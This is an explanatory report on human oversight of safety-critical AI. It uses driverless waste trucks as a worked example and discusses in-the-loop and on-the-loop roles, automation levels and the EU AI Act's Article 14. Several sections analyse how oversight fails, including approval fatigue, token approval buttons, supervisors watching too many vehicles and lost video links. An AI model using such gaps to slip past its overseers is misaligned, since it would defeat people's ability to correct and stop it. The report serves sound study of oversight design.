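# Human oversight of safety-critical AI: the law, the designs and their limits, with driverless waste collection as the example

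## What a driverless waste vehicle does and where people come in

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people can understand what the system is doing, watch it while it runs, overrule it and stop it. Lawmakers ask for this mainly where AI is safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill someone, such as in medical devices, industrial machinery or vehicles. How much protection oversight gives depends on the details of the task, such as whether the overseer is a doctor with an hour to check a diagnosis or a technician with two seconds to stop a press. This report therefore uses one example, driverless waste collection.

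A driverless waste collection vehicle is heavy, works a few steps from people's front doors, and does several dangerous things besides driving. Such vehicles already exist, but they are at a very early stage.

### The parts of a collection round

Two kinds of truck do most residential collection, according to Popular Science. On a rear-loader, workers throw bags into the back by hand or hang a bin on a mechanical tipper. A side-loader has a hydraulic arm that grips the bin at the kerb, empties it and puts it back, so a single driver can do the job without leaving the cab. These trucks weigh 40,000 to 60,000 pounds (roughly 18 to 27 tonnes) and repeat the same cycle hundreds of times before they are full.

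The cycle starts with driving between stops. The Belgian road safety body VIAS Institute summarises the standard engineering definition of driving as covering steering, braking, changing lanes and turning, but not choosing the destination or the points to pass on the way. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of this driving within set conditions. The waste company therefore still decides which streets get a collection on Tuesday. The people at risk while the truck moves are pedestrians, cyclists, anyone who steps out between parked cars, and the truck's own crew, who spend their shift in the road.

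Reversing a heavy vehicle is riskier than driving it forward because drivers struggle to see who is behind them, even with a camera. Some areas forbid such vehicles to reverse at all, and others require a co-worker to stand behind the truck and check that the road is clear, according to Irish Trucker's *Safety in focus when Volvo Trucks and Renova test autonomous refuse truck* (2017).

The vehicle's next task is to find and lift the bin. On some side-loaders, sensors line up the arm, and on others the driver does it with a joystick. One argument for the arm is that it takes loaders off the street, where they are exposed to passing traffic. But the arm can injure anyone between the truck and the bin, and it can hit anything in its path if the driver pulls away with it still out. Children are a particular worry. The head of solid waste in Mesa, Arizona, warned in an interview with ABC15 that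 garbage trucks fascinate them, and they come close to look.

A hydraulic blade then compacts the waste by pushing it deeper into the body, which lets one truck carry 12 to 14 tons. The person most exposed is the loader at the rear opening, whose hands are near the blade. Finally, the truck unloads at a landfill, transfer station or recycling plant, where a moving wall inside the body pushes the whole load out of the back in one mass. This endangers site workers on foot rather than residents. Automation is reaching these sites separately. The North American waste company WM (2026) has run a remote-controlled bulldozer at an Arizona landfill since late 2025 and plans to test an autonomous landfill compactor with the manufacturer Caterpillar.

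An ADS takes over the driving, including reversing, but not the lift, the blade or the ejector wall, which have their own controls. A driverless truck can therefore still leave much of the dangerous work to a person standing next to the machine.

### The Swedish trial of 2017

The truck maker Volvo and the Swedish waste company Renova tested a self-driving refuse truck with roughly this arrangement. Volvo Group's *Volvo pioneers autonomous, self-driving refuse truck in the urban environment* (2017) describes a truck that follows a pre-programmed route, constantly monitors its surroundings with sensors, and stops immediately if an obstacle appears in its path.

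According to the fuller account in Irish Trucker, a person drove the truck by hand on the first visit to a neighbourhood while the on-board system mapped the route with sensors and GPS. On later visits the truck had the route and bin stops stored. At the first stop the driver climbed out, wheeled the bin to the rear and emptied it with the ordinary controls. The driver then gave a command, and the truck reversed to the next bin by itself. It could steer around a parked car blocking the street if there was enough room.

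The truck drove in reverse so that the worker could stay beside the compactor instead of walking to the cab and climbing in at every stop. Volvo and Renova hoped this would spare workers' knees. IEEE Spectrum's *Volvo Takes the Right First Step in Autonomous Garbage Collection* includes a comment from Sean Brennan, a researcher who worked with Volvo on a related project, that the Swedish refuse workers' union could not recall a single member who had retired because of age rather than injury.

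Besides loading, the worker had two jobs. One was to command the truck to move to the next bin, which it would not do on its own (engineers call this a human-in-the-loop design). The other was to act as lookout. According to Volvo Group, the worker walked ahead of the reversing truck, along the same path, with a full view of where it was going. The three jobs hardly interfered with each other, because the truck stood still while the worker handled a bin and moved, at about walking pace, only when the worker's hands were free.

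Evan Ackerman, the editor who covered the trial for IEEE Spectrum, thought the autonomy problem here was not especially hard, and his reason has to do with failure more than with driving. A slow truck with an attentive person beside it can fail safely in plenty of ways, by stopping dead or by handing control back. Most self-driving cars may have no equivalent. (He also guessed that the worker carried a wireless emergency stop, but it was a guess.)

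A system's safe state is the condition it goes to when it fails or someone stops it. In vehicle law, the term is "minimal risk condition". For a waste truck, this means standing still with the lifting gear halted. This state is only relatively safe, because the truck may stop across a tram line or the lift may stop halfway and leave a full bin hanging in the air.

Almost everything public about the trial's safety comes from Volvo. In May 2017 the company claimed that driving was equally safe in both directions, but it planned to carry out its "extremely thorough evaluation" only after the project finished at the end of that year. Volvo also wrote, correctly, that a lot of research and testing remained before such trucks could become a reality.

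### Two vans in Brussels

The newest European trial uses a smaller vehicle, and the person watching it is in a different place. AutoLog, a year-long pilot in Brussels, began on 30 November 2026 with two electric vans from the Chinese company Neolix. According to The Brussels Times, the two-kilometre route runs from a depot near Brussels-Midi station to the city centre. The depot belongs to STALEM, a local non-profit logistics organisation, and the third partner is Espaces-Mobilités, a mobility consultancy. The organisers chose the route because it is difficult, with little space and many pedestrians.

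Little of this has started. In early December 2026 the vans were in a two-week phase of mapping their surroundings. Tests of their safety in ordinary traffic follow in late December and January, and the city may add routes later. Waste collection is still a plan. Neolix (2026) listed it alongside parcel delivery in September, when it announced the project and its application for a test permit.

Accounts of that plan differ. A report by the Spanish news agency EFE, published in Infobae, describes users scanning a QR code to receive a parcel or drop off a bag of household rubbish. *Şehrin çöplerini sürücüsüz araçlara toplatacaklar*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes the vans taking waste from businesses in the centre. The organisers may intend both. Who loads the vans makes some difference to safety, because shop staff who load the same van every morning learn how it behaves, unlike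 a passer-by with a bag.

On either account, people put the waste in. The Brussels plans don't involve lifting bins or compacting waste. People's Daily Online says the Neolix vans in the Chinese city of Qingdao have no driver's section or steering wheel, can carry one tonne and have a top speed of 45 km/h.

An operator in a control centre replaces the Swedish worker's eyes, watching the vans constantly and able to intervene if needed. A person who does this away from the vehicle is a remote supervisor, whatever title the local law uses. This is a human-on-the-loop design because the van acts by itself and the supervisor may never intervene.

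Remote supervision is easy to confuse with remote driving, and Belgium has an example of each. *Colruyt is rolling out a driverless delivery vehicle in Leuven* (Neerman, 2026) describes an unmanned grocery vehicle that an operator steers from a distance using camera footage. A manager said the vehicle could drive itself, but its permit did not allow it. If the video link fails in Leuven, nobody is driving, whereas the Brussels van would lose its remote supervisor but still have its ADS.

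### How rare driverless collection still is

AI on waste trucks more often warns a human driver. In 2026 Mesa began fitting such a system to three of its 90 trucks as a pilot. Five to seven cameras on each truck detect people or objects in its path, and an alarm sounds in the cab. The alarm also sounds if the driver moves off with the lifting arm out. The driver still does all the driving, makes every decision and can ignore an alarm they think is wrong, whereas the Brussels operator's job is to watch a machine. City officials gave safety as the main reason for the pilot. They also reported 95 damage claims involving Mesa's garbage trucks between June 2024 and April 2026, or about one per truck. These are claims rather than injuries, and the pilot has not yet shown whether the alarms reduce them.

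The National Academies' *Automated Garbage Collection* (2024), a review of the American evidence, found that lifting arms were common and that drivers usually operated them. It also found that autonomous refuse trucks did not appear to be on sale, and it noted no evaluation of a pilot in the United States. The only autonomous truck it described was Volvo's, which had been trialled seven years earlier.

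*西兴街道无人垃圾分类收运车上岗 分类投放告别“赶时间”* (颉 and 金, 2026) describes a small driverless vehicle that began a trial in an apartment complex in Hangzhou, China, in August 2026. It makes two hour-long rounds a day, waiting one minute outside each building while residents bring down their food waste and general rubbish. Residents can also summon it by phone at midday. It is probably the closest thing in operation to driverless collection of household waste, though it serves only one complex.

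Elsewhere in the country, driverless vans carry recyclables. The city of Zibo has 20 of them, which collect about ten tonnes a day from people who book a pick-up and load the van themselves, according to 鲁网's *收废品“卷”进无人驾驶！淄博一台小车，重构“老行当”* (2026). In Juye county, a recycling firm has used driverless vehicles since December 2025 to empty three neighbourhood collection points, where people also do the loading, according to 华龙网's *不光能送快递，县乡干洗店、回收站都用上了无人配送车* (2026).

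In both places the vans work within many limits. Zibo keeps its vans off the roads before 09:00 and from 16:30 to 19:00. In Juye, technicians must map every route beforehand, and the vans slow down in heavy rain, fog and poor light, or stop running in the worst of it. The roads, speeds, weather and times for which an ADS is approved are its operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain". Even within these conditions, the vans get stuck. When the Juye reporters rode along, a van paused for about 30 seconds at a badly parked car or a dead traffic light before going on, and staff had to steer it remotely through narrow village roads. Some local motorists call the vans mobile roadblocks because they are slow.

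Other Chinese cities have driverless machines that clean streets, which is a different job from collecting waste. Shenyang put 12 on its main roads in March 2026, as 人民網日本語版's *自動運転の大型清掃車隊が瀋陽に導入* (2026) reports.

The Gulf has the pieces of a driverless waste vehicle, but nobody there has combined them. Dubai's first electric waste truck has a driver, with cameras to help the driver see (WAM, *Dubai Municipality introduces first fully electric waste collection vehicle*, 2026). In Abu Dhabi, AI-equipped vehicles look for overflowing bins but do not empty them (WAM, *Tadweer Group introduces AI-powered inspection vehicles to strengthen waste monitoring*, 2026). Self-driving trucks there haul freight in an industrial zone (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi launches pilot operation of autonomous trucks*, 2026).

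Singapore is similar. The Straits Times' *NEA to use robot sweepers at more parks* covers autonomous machines that sweep park pavements. In late November 2026, Neolix won approval to move its delivery van from a closed circuit to trials on public roads, according to The Business Times' *China's Neolix gets nod to test self-driving delivery vehicle in Singapore*. No city in any of these places appears to run, as a regular service, a full-size truck that drives itself and empties household bins.

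### The example fleet

The example from here on is therefore a hypothetical one, in which a city's waste company runs full-size trucks that drive themselves at up to 20 km/h between stops. One loader works on foot beside each truck, bringing bins to the lift and operating it. One remote supervisor in a control room watches several trucks. The loader's role is modelled on Sweden and the supervisor's on Brussels, but the fleet goes beyond both in speed or in the number of vehicles per person.

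The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, calls the two organisations involved the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Here that is the manufacturer that sells the truck with its ADS. The deployer uses the system in its work, which here means the waste company. The provider decides what the supervisor's screen shows and what the stop button does. The deployer decides how many trucks one supervisor watches, and its decisions also affect how tired that person is by the end of a shift.

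The fleet operates on mapped residential streets, in the weather and at the hours its approval covers. A truck's safe state is a standstill with the lifting gear halted, and it should reach that state without help if the ADS fails.

People walk at about 5 km/h, so a loader can keep up with a truck that creeps from one house to the next, as in Sweden. When the stops are further apart, a truck travelling at its 20 km/h limit soon leaves the loader behind. The remote supervisor is then the only member of staff in a position to stop it, and may be looking at a different truck.

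## Human in the loop and human on the loop

People often describe both the loader and the remote supervisor in the example fleet as "in the loop", but the truck keeps driving if the supervisor looks away, whereas the bin stays on the pavement unless the loader works the lift.

A design has a human in the loop when the system cannot complete a given action until a person has done or approved something. It has a human on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the action happens even when the person does nothing, the person is at most on the loop. An engineer can check this on a test track by leaving the supervisor's chair empty and seeing whether the truck moves.

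Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop has to be decided separately for each action. A waste truck steers, brakes, reverses, lifts and compacts, and the same person can be in the loop for one of these actions and on the loop for another.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define both terms exactly. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of that process can produce an output without the person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if two conditions hold. First, the process produces its output in every default run, meaning every run in which nobody from outside steps in. Second, in some possible run, the person steps in and prevents, changes or overrides the output, or the process itself. Baum and Laux call this involvement corrective and compare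 the person to a switch.

A supervisor may watch a truck all morning and rightly never intervene. If the truck needed the supervisor's approval before each move, the supervisor was in the loop, however routine the approvals were. If it didn't, the supervisor was on the loop, and watching did not change what the truck did that morning. Their presence still mattered, because they would have stopped a bad move. When a supervisor on the loop does intervene, that outcome depends on them just as it would on someone in the loop.

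Corrections can also come at different times. The fleet's supervisor watches the trucks live. A safety manager might read the week's logs on Friday and have a setting changed. Someone might also decide, before any truck leaves the depot, that all of them must slow to 10 km/h past a school. Baum and Laux class all three as on the loop and call them synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory, respectively, but only the live supervisor can change a decision while a truck is making it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people overseeing an AI system through periodic review, adopts the same classification and predicts that periodic review will become more common because it scales better as systems act more on their own. However, a log review on Friday can't prevent a waste truck from hitting a cyclist earlier that week.

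Baum and Laux also claim that human oversight is always an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They argue that an overseer has to be outside the system, which excludes anyone whose approval it needs to run, because that person is a working part of it.

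Other definitions point the same way. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes oversight as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the layer where people do a task with AI from the layer that oversees it. In their hospital example, the emergency doctor who reads a brain scan with an AI tool belongs to the task, and the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight. (Baum and Laux are among that paper's many authors, so it isn't independent support.)

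The claim that an overseer cannot be a necessary link in the process is largely true by definition, if oversight means correcting the process from outside. It is still useful because it rules out the common shortcut of adding an approval button and calling that oversight. The button puts a human in the loop, but it doesn't yet provide oversight, since the person may click without looking. Baum and Laux conclude that Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight, may protect people better than the rule in EU data protection law against decisions "based solely on automated processing", which a company can satisfy by adding a token human.

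One person may be both in the loop and on the loop. The loader works the lift, which is an in-the-loop job, and may also be the nearest person able to stop the truck. Working the machine keeps the loader engaged, but it can leave them too close to the work to check it critically. One suggested remedy is a separate reviewer who looks at patterns across the whole fleet.

### Out of the loop and in command

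Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reserve "out of the loop" for a machine that never consults a person and that nobody can interrupt. When a machine acts without consulting anyone, it therefore also matters whether somebody could have stopped it in time.

Baum and Laux's definition of being on the loop is weak on timing because it requires only that an intervention be possible. Read literally, it covers a supervisor who needs five seconds to stop something that takes half a second. They address this with an example, saying that nobody is meaningfully on the loop, in real time, for a car's emergency braking. Human Rights Watch addressed the problem explicitly in its 2012 report on armed robots, *Losing Humanity*, which counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the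 loop.

"Human in command" is a looser idea from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019 by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission set up the group as an independent body (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). In the guidelines, being in command means overseeing the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and deciding whether, when and how to use it. A city council that keeps driverless trucks out of the market street on Saturdays is in command of them in this sense, even if it never watches one operate.

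The same guidelines define "in the loop" as the ability of a human to intervene in every decision cycle, which they describe as often neither possible nor desirable. Baum and Laux instead require that human intervention be necessary. A waste company could therefore call the remote supervisor of the same truck "in the loop" under the 2019 wording and "on the loop" under the 2026 wording.

### Where the terms came from

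The term "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents accidental harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises serious actions; and machine learning, where the person's feedback trains the model.

In control engineering, the loop was a real circuit in which a sensor sent a signal to a controller, the controller moved a motor, and the sensor measured the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) reproduces an early drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-authors in which the circuit extends to a person who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. As automation spread, operators had less to do. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with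 very high responsibility and very little work.

Aviation researchers then used "out of the loop" for a pilot who had lost track of what the aircraft was doing. Such a pilot might have full authority to take over but not know that it was necessary.

In the debate about weapons, the phrase concerns authority to use force. Human Rights Watch (2013) described an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can stop the attack. The US Department of Defense sorts weapons differently and counts on-the-loop weapons as autonomous. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

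The labels can also describe either what a machine can do or how it is used. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can fly a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. The operator was therefore in the loop in practice. A waste truck could similarly change category through a setting or an operating procedure, with no new hardware.

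In machine learning, "human in the loop" has the meaning furthest from safety, often referring to a person who labels examples for a model to learn from. If the waste company paid staff to mark bins and bags in old camera footage, a machine learning engineer could correctly say that the fleet had humans in the loop, even though none of those staff could stop a truck.

Even specialists in one field disagree about these terms. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper on military command, Cowen and Williams (2021) describe a user as "in the loop" if they have complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" if they control only the planning. By this definition, a supervisor with a stop button, the standard case of a human on the loop for Baum and Laux, is much closer to being "in the loop".

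### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out an older scheme, with ten levels instead of two categories. It studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, which are somewhat like driverless waste trucks. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it determines that it should. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

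Baum and Laux point out that the scale presents the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more step, although it changes the kind of role the person has. For example, a fleet supervisor might see a picture of a yard entrance and a button on the screen. At level 5 the truck reverses only if the supervisor presses the button, while at level 6 it reverses after ten seconds unless the supervisor stops it. The two screens could look almost identical, and the difference would show only when the supervisor was busy with another truck and did not respond.

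At level 7 and above, a person cannot stop an action because they hear of it afterwards or not at all, though they may be able to stop the next one. The supervisor of a truck that makes hundreds of small steering corrections on a street can be out of the loop for each correction but on the loop for the journey.

A single level for a whole vehicle gives little information. The 2000 version rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

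### The example fleet, function by function

The table applies the inaction test to one truck. The entries are design choices, and another manufacturer could make different ones.

| Function | If no person does anything | Who, and in which role |
|---|---|---|
| Driving between stops | The truck drives on | Remote supervisor, on the loop |
| Passing an obstacle that the ADS cannot identify | The truck stands and waits | Remote supervisor, in the loop |
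| Reversing into a yard | The truck waits at the entrance | Remote supervisor, in the loop for the start and on the loop once the truck is moving |
| Emergency braking | The truck brakes | Nobody can step in before it is over: out of the loop |
| Lifting a bin | The bin stays on the ground | Loader, in the loop |
| Compacting after each bin | The blade runs | Loader with a stop button, on the loop |
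| Changing speed limits or braking thresholds | The old settings stay | Engineers and safety staff, on the loop in advance |
| Keeping the trucks in service | The rounds continue | City and waste company, in command |

Emergency braking deliberately has no human in the loop, because a brake that needed human approval would act too late. But a truck that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause a cyclist behind it to hit the tailgate. People influence the braking beforehand, when they set how readily it triggers.

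Reversing into a yard has to be split into two stages because the person's role changes partway through. In the Swedish trial, too, the worker commanded each move and then kept watch.

The table applies only while the video link works. If the link fails, the supervisor's approval never arrives and the truck stays outside the yard, so the functions with a human in the loop come to a standstill. Between stops, however, the truck would keep driving with nobody watching, unless the provider had built it to go to its safe state when the link failed. The US Department of Defense put a similar rule into its weapons directive before the 2023 update. If an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon loses communications, it must not go on to attack targets that no operator had selected.

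### Three hard cases

Suppose a truck meets a fallen branch, stops, and sends the supervisor a request to drive round it. The supervisor is in the loop for that manoeuvre, but the truck's automated driving system determines when to stop and send a request. If the system misclassifies a child's scooter as a flat piece of cardboard, it sends nothing, and for that moment the supervisor is only on the loop. This design gives people a veto only when the system has detected a problem. Standing still can also do harm, for example if the truck blocks an ambulance while the supervisor is busy. A test based on whether the truck moves will not reveal that harm.

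Suppose a loader's only control over the truck's movement is a red stop button. The truck moves unless the loader presses it, so the loader is on the loop. Whether the loader is also an overseer depends on other things, such as training and whether the loader is facing the truck or bent over a bin. A passer-by who could reach the button would also be on the loop in the causal sense, but nobody would call the passer-by an overseer. Suppose instead that the truck moves only while the loader holds a button down, which machine builders call a hold-to-run control. The loader is then in the loop, and if the loader trips and lets go, the truck stops.

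Last, a supervisor approves every yard request within a second. The truck still cannot move without the click, so the supervisor is in the loop. Nothing suggests, though, that anyone is checking whether the yard is clear. Such habits form easily. With ten trucks each sending a request every three minutes, a request arrives every 18 seconds, all shift long. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same pattern among users of AI agents, who approve so many prompts that they stop paying attention, and they use the name "approval fatigue" for it. Some protection survives. If the supervisor collapses or the link fails, no truck backs into a yard. The approvals have stopped working as a judgement and still work as a dead man's switch. (An instant approval can also be correct, if the yard is plainly empty.)

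### Objections to the two-way split

Wilson and colleagues want to drop the loop metaphor altogether. In Sheridan's loop, the human receives information and sends instructions back to the machine. They argue that when an AI system scores a job application, no instructions go back to it, so "in the loop" takes on its everyday sense of being kept informed. The phrase then reassures people without giving them any information, which Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing, after greenwashing. They also see a legal motive for companies to claim that a human is involved, because the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role.

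Much of this doesn't apply to a truck, which has sensors, motors and a real return path, but the warning about information does. A supervisor with perfect video still has very little control if the stop command is delayed by two seconds. The inaction test also shows only what happens without a person, so whether their presence improves matters needs separate evidence.

Others think the phrase "human in the loop" puts the wrong party at the centre. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) repeats an argument by Natarajan and colleagues that many supposed human-in-the-loop systems have an AI in the loop, because people make the decisions and the software helps. Mesa's camera alarms are a good example, and they should be judged by whether drivers hit fewer things rather than by how accurate the cameras are. The objection is fair, because the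 inaction test gives the same label to the Mesa driver, who does the whole job, and the supervisor who approves a yard entry by pressing a button. Sheridan's levels separate the two, which is a reason to keep the older scale alongside the two categories.

Chiodo and colleagues instead classify oversight by whether the human's answer can change the result. They borrow from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, and treat the human as an outside source that a program can consult. A person who can only accept or halt falls under "trivial monitoring", even if the machine must wait for the answer. A person who makes one real choice at the end performs an "endpoint action", and one whom the machine consults repeatedly has an "involved interaction".

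If the supervisor can only approve or refuse the truck's planned path round the branch, Baum and Laux would say the supervisor is in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues would say they are trivially monitoring. If the screen offered three paths, Chiodo and colleagues would call the choice an endpoint action. A buyer of trucks should want to know how both schemes classify the supervisor. Baum and Laux's depends on whether the truck waits for approval, which determines what happens when the supervisor is absent. Chiodo and colleagues' depends on how much the supervisor can change, and so how far their judgement can affect the outcome when they are present. Chiodo and colleagues accept that someone who can only halt a process may have a crucial safety role.

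The answer also depends on how one describes the action, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. If the action is Tuesday's round, and a dispatcher must press a button at six in the morning to start it, the dispatcher is in the loop for the entire round, even after going home. The definitions do not rule out this description. The remedy is to apply the test to each movement that could injure someone, such as pulling away from the kerb, reversing or lowering the lift, and to ask the manufacturer for an answer for each one.

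## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, and it puts most of the work on the company that makes the system. It does not use the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop". High-risk is the most strictly regulated class of system that the Act permits. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I, or if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of the AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

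The example fleet's trucks come under Article 14 only indirectly, through vehicle and machinery law, but Annex III directly covers some of the waste company's office software. Suppose the company buys a program that draws up the weekly rota for 200 drivers and loaders. It scores each worker from 0 to 100 on punctuality, bins emptied per hour and willingness to take extra shifts, and gives the best rounds to the highest scorers. The program can't physically injure anyone, but it can deprive someone of overtime pay or a promotion, and the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

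### The five paragraphs

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, amended dozens of the Act's provisions in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14. The current text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it during the period in which it is in use. If the rota program displayed only the finished rota and not the scores behind it, even a diligent planner could not oversee it properly, and the provider would be at fault. The program is in use for months or years, so paragraph 1 can hardly mean that somebody must watch it at every moment.

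Under paragraph 2, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For the rota program, such misuse might be a depot manager consulting the scores when choosing whom to dismiss. Under the same paragraph, oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. One of those is Article 9, on risk management, which requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and then control the ones that remain. A provider that knows its scores penalise loaders on hilly rounds must therefore correct the scores if it can, rather than only warn planners.

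Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the rota program could hold back each rota until the planner has opened the reasons for the scores, or the waste company, as deployer, could have someone with no productivity target check the scores every week. The provider has to identify the measures before the sale, but it may leave the waste company to carry out all of them, provided that this is commensurate.

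Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves;
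- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A planner who knows that the program has no data about hills will wonder why the crew from the steep side of town always scores 55. The planner also needs to know whether 55 is a percentage of a target or a position among colleagues. When someone presses the stop button, the program needs a safe state, as a truck does. If the planner switches it off on Sunday night and nothing replaces it, 200 people won't know when to work on Monday. The safe state is probably the last approved rota, with a person planning by hand from there.

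Paragraph 4 gives people these abilities but does not require their use on any given day, and it does not limit how much effort each one may take. If accepting a rota takes one click and changing it takes a written justification for every shift, the planner can override the program but has a good reason not to.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This double check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, an exception that could cover many of the most likely users. Even then, Article 26 forbids the police from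 taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage.

### No general duty to approve each output

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that puts people in the loop, by barring anyone from acting on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. Its wording suggests that the other paragraphs leave out this condition deliberately. The check comes "in addition" to the measures under paragraph 3. If those measures already required a person to approve every output, paragraph 5 would only have needed to raise the number of people from one to two. The verbs in paragraph 4 also suggest this, since a person mostly overrides, reverses or interrupts something the system has already produced or begun.

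Article 14 therefore allows the waste company, in principle, to send out the rota automatically each Friday, with a planner who watches for problems and can change it. This is called human-on-the-loop oversight.

In some cases, though, oversight may be commensurate with the risk only if a person approves a decision before it takes effect. If the program could also end temporary contracts by itself, the power to reverse a dismissal a week later would be poor protection for a loader who had already lost a week's pay. The provider would struggle to defend a design without an approval step. Before the sale, the provider judges which measures are commensurate, and an authority may later disagree.

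An approve button alone would not satisfy Article 14, because the person pressing it must also be able to understand the system's scores, doubt them and stop the program. Lawyers' summaries are sometimes less precise. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing for employers, lists "human in the loop" among the obligations for high-risk systems, which does little harm as shorthand.

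### What the deployer must do

Article 14 mostly covers the product, while Article 26 covers the overseers, who work for the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior planner who sees that a score is wrong but needs the depot manager's permission to change it lacks the authority. A planner with ten minutes to check 200 scores arguably lacks the support.

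This duty is separate from the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the Digital Omnibus relaxed. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the amended rule expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the competence the task needs.

The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. After a serious incident it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected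 workers before using a high-risk system at work. Within these limits the deployer may organise its own staff and resources as it chooses.

Article 13 obliges the provider to write instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, including the tools that help people interpret the output, so that a planner knows what to look for. Article 12 obliges the provider to build a system that automatically records events. The deployer must keep those logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them, and an investigator can later use them to check whether the planner looked.

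### What "effective" and "commensurate" leave open

Paragraph 1 requires systems that people *can* effectively oversee. A narrow reading would require only that the provider's screens and instructions allow a competent, rested planner to catch errors. A broader reading would require that real planners do catch them in ordinary working conditions. The narrow reading makes some sense, because the provider doesn't choose the planners. But Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law has to assess oversight measures by their effectiveness, and that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether the measures worked.

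Under either reading, the Act does not specify what share of a system's mistakes an overseer has to catch, how quickly, or how many systems one person may oversee. If the planner finds six unfair scores out of ten, Article 14 does not settle whether that is enough. Companies will need some way of testing whether oversight is effective, and the article doesn't describe one.

"Commensurate" is open in a different way, because risk, autonomy and context of use can justify different levels of oversight. The rota program is fairly autonomous, since it issues rotas unprompted, but its mistakes emerge slowly and a planner can correct most of them. A tool that only advises a manager on whom to dismiss is much less autonomous, but a mistake can lead to someone losing their job. Most people would want closer oversight of the advisory tool. Article 14 allows this but contains no rule for weighing the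 three factors.

Laux and Ruschemeier trace part of the difficulty to the two legal traditions that the Act combines. Product safety law treats harm as measurable and compares it with an acceptable level of risk. Fundamental rights law tests whether each interference with a right is proportionate and seeks the greatest possible protection for the individual. The first approach works well for the dangers of a lifting arm, but less well for a loader's complaint that a score puts older workers at a disadvantage.

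### The automation bias clause

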